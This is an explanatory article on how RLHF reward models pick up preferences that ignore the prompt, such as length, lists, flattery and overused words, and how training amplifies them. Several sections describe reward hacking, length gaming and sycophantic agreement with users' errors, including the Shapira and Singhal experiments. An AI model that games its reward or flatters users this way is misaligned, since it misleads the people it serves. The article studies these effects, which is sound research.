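# Prompt-Irrelevant Preferences in Human Feedback Data and How Models Exploit Them

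## How people's choices become a reward, and what it means for a choice to ignore the prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of chat models have used it or similar methods since ChatGPT made it famous. They use people's judgements because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect these choices and train the model to produce more of what people chose.

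Some choices depend on features unrelated to the question, such as an answer's length, bullet points, flattering tone, or use of a favourite word. A model trained on the choices can learn to produce these features in every answer, as if they made it better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the training that comes after a model has learned to continue internet text into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, is in Lambert's account largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest part is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong. Preference fine-tuning has no such check and relies on people's choices, or a model's imitation of them.

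### From two responses to a score

A prompt is whatever the user writes to the model. The model produces two responses to it, and an annotator, who may be paid or a volunteer, reads both and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label make up a preference pair. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere "and stuff", so the annotator picks the first.

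Lambert points out that the label means only that the annotator preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced these marks to a binary signal for training. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice, so it is the same whether an annotator picked a response because it was correct or because its layout was neat.

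Annotators cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a stand-in for them. This is the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

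P(A chosen over B, given x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores means an even chance. A gap of 1 means that A has about a 73% chance of being the chosen response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

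loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when the rejected response leads by 1.

Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt matter here, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports the scores a public reward model gave to identical responses under pairs of prompts with the race or gender swapped. The scores were about 0.24 higher on average under the white and male prompts. That constant offset has no effect on a training algorithm that compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt. A prompt-irrelevant preference can therefore only be found in the gap between the scores of two responses.

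### Three ways to use the score

The language model that developers train to earn a high score goes by the name of policy. The classic way of training it is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to run off the rails into repeated text or nonsense that happens to score well, so developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

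average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting. A large β keeps the policy close to home. This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. One can rewrite the objective as a single KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted version of the starting model, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

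new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The starting model, in other words, supplies the candidates, and the score tilts the odds among them.

In best-of-N, the developer leaves the model unchanged, samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N, like lowering β, gives the score more influence over what the user sees.

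Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and turns it round: if the best policy is the starting model tilted by the score, then the score must equal β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a constant. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β log [new(chosen)/old(chosen)] − β log [new(rejected)/old(rejected)] )

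*Lecture 6* of the same course presents DPO as a method that combines reward model training and policy training into one step. This saves a good deal of work, but it removes the separate reward model, the one component an auditor could have tested on its own. DPO also offers no protection against bad preference pairs, which now train the policy directly.

### A test for prompt-irrelevance

One can test whether a preference depends on the prompt by holding the two responses fixed, changing the prompt, and seeing whether the preference changes. A prompt-irrelevant preference stays the same whatever the prompt.

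The choice between the two explanations of the blue sky depended on the prompt. If the prompt had instead asked for a line of dialogue in which a bored teenager explains why the sky is blue, the vague response would have been better. But if an annotator prefers bulleted text to plain prose in an answer to a tax question, and would prefer it just as much in a letter of condolence, that preference does not depend on the prompt.

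If the new prompt is drawn at random, both responses will normally be off topic, and a sensible judge should have little preference between them beyond the quality of the writing. A prompt written for the purpose can instead make the losing response the right one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built training pairs this way. Where annotators had chosen the longer response, it added to the prompt a request for a response "as short as possible" and reversed the label. Where they had chosen the shorter one, it asked for the longest possible response. A reward model that judges by length alone cannot get both the original and the altered pair right. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, generalises the idea by having a language model write, for each of several responses, a realistic prompt that only that response logically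 fits.

With a reward model, the test compares the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) under two prompts. Few gaps will stay exactly constant, so prompt-irrelevance is a matter of degree. Mao and colleagues therefore split each score into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part.

A preference for agreeing with the user depends on the prompt, though people often group it with preferences for length and lists. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines this bias as a preference for endorsing whatever stance the user has signalled. If the user's message switches sides on an issue, the favoured response switches too, so the preference is not prompt-irrelevant by the test. It is a different kind of fault, and a reward model can acquire it only by attending to what the user believes. General flattery, such as calling every question brilliant, would fit any prompt and so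 counts as prompt-irrelevant.

### Virtues, tastes and accidents

A preference can be useful even if it stays the same for every prompt. Clear grammar and honesty improve almost any answer. A reward model works as intended when it rewards these qualities under every prompt, and developers want a policy to learn them everywhere. Exceptions, such as a novelist who wants a character to lie or misspell words, are rare and usually clear from the prompt.

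Annotators may also like long answers, headings, a confident manner or a warm opening line, and may pick the response that has them when its substance is equal or even slightly worse. Lambert lists several such tendencies, including verbosity, formatting habits and prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has a disproportionate effect on the choice. Developers seldom think to warn annotators about these tendencies because they fall outside the criteria people normally write down.

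Other prompt-irrelevant preferences are accidents of how the data was gathered, and need not be preferences anyone holds. Many preference datasets now contain constructed pairs instead of human choices. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The large model's responses are presumably better, but any verbal habit that it has and the small one lacks will also show up consistently in the chosen responses, so the labels give no way to separate the habit from the quality.

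*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports something close to this. Reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built from, and those trained on preference data from the Tulu project, which included responses by a Tulu model, favour Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on another dataset do. The effect is small but statistically significant. The annotators' own state may be another source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions that shift many annotators in the same direction can leave a shared bias in the labels and then in the reward. This is plausible, but so far it is mainly an argument. Outsiders can rarely check for such effects because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

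Tastes and accidents cause trouble because they involve features that are correlated with being chosen but don't make the response better for the person who asked. Researchers call these spurious features, or shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives verbosity and an agreeable tone as examples. The harm appears when a policy carries such a feature over to prompts where it is useless or gets in the way.

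People can disagree about which features of a response are virtues and which are matters of taste. Lambert argues at length against treating style as decoration, because the form in which information is presented affects how well people take it in. On that view, a numbered list in reply to a question about better sleep is part of the answer's value. Much then depends on whose preferences the reward should represent. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) notes that the target is the preference of real users, but developers rely on a small group of labellers. A taste for lists has some claim to be a virtue if users share it, but not if labellers like lists because they have hundreds of responses to skim, and a preference pair does not show which is the case.

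Some technical definitions avoid the dispute by not separating welcome preferences that ignore the prompt from unwelcome ones. *RRM* (short for robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the causes of a choice into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt, and "context-free artifacts", which depend on the responses alone. Good grammar depends on the responses alone, so it counts as an artifact under this definition. This is convenient for an algorithm, which cannot distinguish good grammar from bold type, but it excludes too much to be a good account of quality. People have to judge, case by case, which constant preferences are welcome.

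### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

A reward model receives both the prompt and the response, but it needs the prompt only when it can't otherwise tell the chosen response from the rejected one. Ordinary preference data contains few such cases. A language model wrote both responses to the same prompt, so both are normally on topic. Liu and colleagues observe that the data never pairs the same two responses with a prompt from another example. Mao and colleagues add that the space of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so different examples typically contain different pairs. Hardly any examples therefore contradict a score based on the responses alone, and the loss falls as long as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens within each pair.

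In the blue-sky pair, a reader who sees only the two responses can still easily tell which is better, and can even infer the question from the better one's opening words. A reward model could learn a good deal about accurate explanation from pairs like this without using the prompt. It would fail only on a third response, three accurate and well-written paragraphs that are wrong solely because the user asked for one sentence.

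A reward model can reduce its loss by using length alone. Liu and colleagues consider a case where the longer response wins in 80% of pairs. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model that cannot tell the responses apart has an average loss of 0.69. If it instead always scores the longer response 1.39 higher, the gap that corresponds to an 80% chance of winning, its average loss falls by more than a quarter, to 0.50. It does this without using the prompt or the meaning of the responses.

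The shortcut also weakens the pressure to learn anything else. How strongly a pair affects the reward model's parameters is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. Before the shortcut, that probability is 50%. Afterwards, it is 20% for every pair in which the longer response won, so four out of five pairs now have less than half their original effect. The remaining pairs, in which the shorter response won, have a larger effect than before, and the reward model may still learn from them to take the question into account.

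Reward models still respond to the prompt. In the experiment with swapped race and gender, responses scored slightly higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when the researchers scored them under the prompt for which the policy had written them. The reward model was evidently responding to the fit between prompt and response. Measurements are needed to determine how much of a typical score gap comes from this fit and how much would remain under any prompt.

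### From a two-to-one preference to a habit

Training can turn a mild preference that ignores the prompt into a strong one. Suppose, for example, that annotators prefer a response with a list to an otherwise equal response without one by two to one, and that 30% of the starting model's responses contain a list.

If people choose lists two to one, they choose them with probability 2/3. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of a response being chosen are e raised to the gap between its score and the other response's score. Odds of 2 therefore mean a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, which is the bonus a well-fitted reward model gives to a list.

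The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. A list adds ln 2 to the score r, so it contributes an extra factor of e^(ln 2/β) = 2^(1/β). The rescaling is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it doesn't affect the odds of a list. These odds grow by a factor of exactly 2^(1/β), provided that the rest of the score has the same distribution in responses with and without lists.

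The starting odds of a list are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. At β = 1 the factor is 2, the new odds are 0.86, and the share of responses with a list is 0.86/1.86, about 46%. At β = 0.2 the factor is 2^5 = 32, the new odds are 13.7, and the share is 13.7/14.7, about 93%.

| Penalty strength β | Factor on the odds | New odds of a list | Share of responses with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
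| 0.5 | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 13.7 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 439 | 99.8% |

The annotators chose lists in 67% of the comparisons. At β = 0.2 the policy uses lists far more often than that. At β = 1 it uses them less often, because the penalty keeps it closer to the starting model, which used them 30% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives the same result for two candidate answers at β = 1, showing that the new share is proportional to the old share times the preference share. Here that means 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20 for lists and 0.70 × 1/3 = 0.23 for the rest, which again gives lists a 46% share. So a penalised policy does not, in general, reproduce the proportions in which people chose, and may overshoot or undershoot them depending on β and the starting model.

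This is where prompt-irrelevance causes harm. Suppose the starting model uses lists in only 2% of its letters of condolence. If the reward model has learned the bonus for lists as a property of responses in general, the odds of a list in these letters grow by the same factor of 32. At β = 0.2, about 40% of them will then contain a list, even if the annotators never saw a letter of condolence.

Best-of-N can amplify a small preference even more, because it selects the highest-scoring response however small its lead. If the responses differ only in whether they contain a list, it will pick one with a list whenever the sample includes one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. Even if annotators preferred lists by only 51 to 49, the share of lists would be 94% for N = 8, whereas under a KL penalty with β = 0.2 the same preference would raise it only from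 30% to 34%. In practice, responses also differ in other ways, so a small bonus changes the choice only when the scores are otherwise close.

These figures describe an ideal optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. The direction of the effect has experimental support, though from the related case of agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the model agreed with the error more often where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction.

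Reward hacking means raising the score one is trained on without achieving, or while harming, what the score stands for. It is a form of specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated while missing its intent. Formal accounts define both terms more precisely, but even these plain definitions show why the list example is hard to classify. A policy that puts lists in 93% of its responses does what the score rewards, and whether that is reward hacking depends on whether the lists help the people who read them.

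## What annotators preferred in seven datasets

The two-to-one preference for lists was an invented figure. To measure real preferences, researchers usually pick a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and check whether people favour it, so they find only what they thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead took seven widely used preference datasets, extracted the features on which responses differ, and then tested which of those features were associated with being chosen.

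The labels in these datasets come from different sources. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena put a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Recruited annotators labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of conversations about people's values. In the Reddit dataset, the responses are comments on a post, and upvotes decide the winner. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the Tulu project's preference mixture, which a language model labelled. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results concern matters of judgement.

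### From pairs of responses to named features

The procedure starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Each response gets 1,536 numbers, and subtracting one response's list from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ. Nobody can read such a record directly, so the researchers pass it to a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that must rebuild its input from a code in which most entries are zero. Here the code has 32 entries, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair:

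d = embedding(A) − embedding(B) ≈ W z, where z has 32 entries, mostly zero

Because space in z is so limited, the network has to use its entries for the differences that recur most often. Each entry is a feature, with a positive value when response A shows more of it and a negative value when B does.

To put a feature into words, the researchers show a language model five pairs with high values and ask what sets the two responses apart. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values. Last comes a logistic regression for each feature:

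P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Responses with headings tend to be long, and long responses tend to win, so without ℓ a taste for length would pass for a taste for headings.

Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. This is a response's chance of winning when it shows more of the feature than the other response, minus its chance when it shows less, at equal length. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a change of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins roughly 59.5% of the time and the other 40.5%.

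The features predict choices moderately well. Their average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They capture 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what drives the choices remains unidentified. The researchers also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written down. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, against 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

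Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the regression cannot show whether a feature caused annotators' choices, but a reward model can learn to favor a feature even if it is only correlated with those choices.

### What a dataset is able to measure

The feature-finding steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways in which its paired responses differ, without using the labels. The regression then uses the labels to identify the expressed preferences, the features that annotators favoured. If both responses in every pair contained a list, the labels could not show whether annotators prefer lists.

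PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can reveal depend on how its responses were generated. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a contentious subject. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four candidates under an instruction to reflect diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or offer practical steps. A preference about environmental advice could therefore show up in Community Alignment but would have had little chance to in PRISM, even with the same annotators.

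### What people chose

The seven datasets yield well over a hundred named features. These are some of the clearest, with the share of pairs in which each occurs:

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 | 45% |
| Refuses the request | Chatbot Arena | −31 | 16% |
| Slang or informal language | Reddit | +7 | 10% |
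| A joke or one-liner in place of advice | Reddit | +3 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options | Community Alignment | −34 | 13% |
| Narrative prose without lists | Community Alignment | −48 | 16% |
| A generic closing question such as "Anything else?" | HH-RLHF | +8 | 9% |

Chatbot Arena annotators thus prefer formatting by about three to two, a milder preference than the invented two to one. Community Alignment annotators prefer lists to prose by nearly three to one. Under the optimum worked out earlier, with β = 0.2, even the Chatbot Arena preference would raise the share of responses with such formatting from 30% to about 75%, if the reward model learned it as a bonus that applies everywhere.

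The preference against refusals is more worrying. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and voters had overwhelmingly picked the second. A reward model they trained on the Arena data got 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark right, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

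### Which of these preferences depend on the prompt

The win rates are averages over many prompts, and Movva and colleagues did not compare the same responses under different prompts. We therefore have to judge for each feature whether the preference would persist in such a test, and reading the examples helps.

The preference for headings and bold type is the best candidate for a prompt-irrelevant preference, because it involves nothing specific to the question and appears in some form in most of the datasets. The closing "Anything else?" is even less tied to the prompt, since it could end almost any conversation.

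Whether a refusal is right depends on the request, so preferences about refusals should too. But if Arena voters mark refusals down even when the request is toxic, they presumably do so for harmless requests as well, and their dislike of refusals would barely depend on the prompt. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference on harmful requests, where responses that engaged with violent or illegal demands lost 14 points.

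The preference against eco-friendly answers almost certainly depends on the prompt, although it looks prompt-irrelevant. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left politically. The examples suggest a simpler explanation, that annotators were rejecting answers that strayed from the question. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. When another wanted to build a first website, the losing response brought up web hosts that run on renewable energy.

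A reward model fitted to these pairs may well learn the wrong rule. If sustainability comes up mostly where it is irrelevant, penalising any talk of it fits the labels about as well as penalising digressions, and is easier to learn. The model would then also penalise a good answer to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions. A reward model can therefore learn to ignore the prompt even when annotators based their choices on it.

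The appeal of jokes and slang depends on where the exchange takes place, not just on the prompt. A one-liner suits a Reddit thread, but the Reddit labels can't show whether the same people would want one from a chatbot.

### Opposite tastes in one training set

To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a few general features and had a language model mark them in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the features compared. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stresses bad consequences, but Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it.

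Developers often pool such datasets to get more training data. Suppose annotators prefer the response with a joke 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% in another, and the reward model gives jokes the same bonus everywhere. In an equal mixture, jokes win half the time, so the best-fitting bonus is zero and the model learns neither preference. If the first dataset supplies three quarters of the pairs, jokes win 55% of the time overall and the bonus is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. The resulting policy leans slightly towards jokes for every user, including those represented by the second dataset's annotators. The size of the bonus depends on how many pairs each dataset contributed, although nobody chose those numbers to reflect whose preferences should count.

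A reward model that uses the prompt could avoid the averaging by learning to recognise which dataset a pair comes from. Reddit posts look quite unlike the dialogues in HH-RLHF, so the model could reward jokes whenever a prompt reads like a Reddit post. This may be unwelcome, because its preference would depend on the user's writing style rather than on what the user needs.

### Disagreement and mistakes

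Annotators disagree within datasets too. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each preference varies among Community Alignment annotators, and the preference for lists over paragraphs varied most by far. Although annotators strongly preferred lists on average, an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, taste explained far more of the disagreement than error did. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, which discards the minority's votes, and the resulting reward models don't reflect the disagreement. On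 MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one leading public reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, not far below the 84% it gave on pairs where annotators agreed.

Some labels are simply wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the verdicts of eight highly ranked reward models. For about 7% of the pairs all eight contradicted the label, and for another 19% only one to three agreed with it. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their reasoning, with the option, missing from the original task, of calling both responses good or both bad. From these explanations the researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels:

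- plain mistakes
- questions whose answer depends on personal taste
- different criteria for a good response
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- pairs in which both responses were harmful
- pairs in which both were false or irrelevant

When all eight models and the new annotators disagreed with the original label, the label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. In one, the user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen response suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needs. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the main cause was different thresholds (37%), followed by different criteria (29%) and taste (28%).

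Random mistakes pull every preference towards an even split, including good ones, but don't create new ones. Forced choices between two bad responses are more worrying for prompt-irrelevant preferences. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators must then choose arbitrarily or rely on inconsequential details, and a neat layout or a confident tone is such a detail.

Reward models are an imperfect yardstick because they may share biases. The same ambiguity appears in *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), where a reward model trained on Anthropic's data still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In the pairs it got wrong both before and after that training, a separate language model agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, against 86% in the pairs it got right both times. Either the human labels in the first group are poor or the two models share a bias.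 The dog example shows that at least some of the labels are poor.

Asking people for their reasons also has limits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analysed PRISM, whose participants had said in advance how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. These stated priorities barely predicted how strongly the corresponding measurable features of the text affected a participant's ratings. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, but the survey had not asked about length or formatting.

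### Words that chatbots overuse

The most familiar prompt-irrelevant habit is the overuse of particular words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. It identified 21 such words that had spread without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. A comparison of regional varieties of English did not support the popular explanation that annotators in countries such as Nigeria use these words more in their own English. In an inconclusive experiment, readers in India showed no significant preference for abstracts with the overused words, and abstracts that opened with "delve" did worse than the alternative.

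Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a better design. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on human preferences, continue the same abstracts, and recorded which words the trained version favoured. Its use of "nuanced" was about 84 times higher. They then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs that matched in length and content but differed sharply in their number of favoured words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and participants preferred the version with more favoured words in 52.4% of them.

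The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, puts the preference at 52.4%. The test statistic of 33 measures the distance of that estimate from zero, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. The estimate is therefore only about one and a half standard errors above an even split, which would not usually count as significant.

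The experiment also can't explain "delve", because the researchers removed every version that contained one of the 21 best-known words. Versions with "nuanced" won only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers have learned to associate such words with chatbots. If so, people who labelled data in 2022 may have reacted differently.

Even taken at face value, the preference is small. Under the earlier formula with β = 0.1, a 52.4 to 47.6 preference multiplies the odds of a word-laden response by about 2.6. An 84-fold rise would need a β of about 0.02, an extremely weak penalty. Unless the original annotators had a much stronger preference, something else in training must have contributed to the rise.

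In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that "rather than" appeared about seven times as often in papers on language technology in 2026 as in 2019. In four open preference datasets, two labelled by people and two by language models, raters favoured responses that contain the phrase, and open reward models favoured it too. Yet two experienced reviewers found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that comparing two responses can reward the phrase in a single answer but can't measure how irritating it becomes with repetition. The same argument would apply to any verbal habit. However, preference training did not make the phrase more common in Tulu 3, the one open model whose training stages they compared, which is evidence against a simple explanation.

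### What the prompt added to the prediction

Movva and colleagues embedded only the responses. As a check, they also embedded each prompt together with its response, but this did not consistently improve their predictions of the annotators' choices.

Annotators may still have checked every response against the user's request. The researchers suggest that a response often reveals its prompt, as the blue-sky answer did, sometimes down to details such as the user's budget. A model that sees only the responses could then reconstruct much of what the annotators checked.

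The method also makes it hard for the prompt to show its worth. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, and the procedure subtracts one embedding from the other. If an embedding were simply the sum of a part for the prompt, f(p), and a part for the response, g, the prompt would cancel completely:

[f(p) + g(A)] − [f(p) + g(B)] = g(A) − g(B)

The subtraction can preserve only the prompt's effect on how a response is read, and a general-purpose embedding may capture little of that effect. The researchers had also excluded mathematics and coding, where an answer's quality depends most obviously on the exact question.

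Other evidence shows that people do take the prompt into account. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt and measured how closely each one resembled the prompt in meaning. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure of relevance was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.6 points for length and 1.9 for lists and headings. The preference for longer responses was also stronger when the prompt was long.

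The finding shows that, in these datasets, a predictor can do about as well from the responses alone as from the responses and prompts embedded together. Developers train on these datasets, so their reward models could learn the shortcut described earlier, but the finding doesn't show whether any particular model has.

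## Longer answers, lists and emojis

Length was the first shortcut that researchers followed from the labels, through the reward model, to the policy. Developers had noticed since at least 2020 that language models write longer answers after RLHF, but mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward models.

### From a slight imbalance to answers twice as long

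Singhal and colleagues used three datasets whose preference labels were made in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes is treated as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses written by a language model, with one response in each pair written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The label follows from the instruction, and nobody compared the responses.

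The longer response was preferred somewhat more often in all three datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight responses to each prompt, and measured the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, to train a policy under a KL penalty.

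| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

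WebGPT's annotators had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on their labels correlated most strongly with length, and the resulting policy's answers more than doubled in length.

A policy can raise its reward by writing better answers of the same length or by writing longer ones. To separate the two for the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better 100-token answers, the average reward in the bin for that length would have risen. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

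The 2% is unreliable because the WebGPT answers had grown so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers shorter. The share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. The 53% on Stack may overstate how much that policy improved in ways other than length, since its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

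### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and trained a policy on this score:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The reward depends only on the answer's length, not on the prompt or the answer's meaning.

The researchers measured simulated preference by having a panel of OpenAI models, in place of annotators, compare each policy's answers to 500 new prompts with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of the time and the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

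The panel itself may like long answers. Singhal and colleagues tested this by sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy, but they won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length training also lowered the win rate, to 53%, even though the answers grew to 167 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty blocks repetitive padding, which the starting model would seldom write, and so forces the policy to lengthen its answers with real description. This explanation is incomplete, because the longest of eight samples also comes from the starting model and still did worse.

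A win rate of 58% is poor evidence that the policy learned from the reward model what people value in an answer, since a rule that does not depend on the question did about as well. The learned reward may still have captured more than length.

### Why balancing the data cut accuracy

To remove the length imbalance from the data, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, then discarded surplus pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one in every group. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

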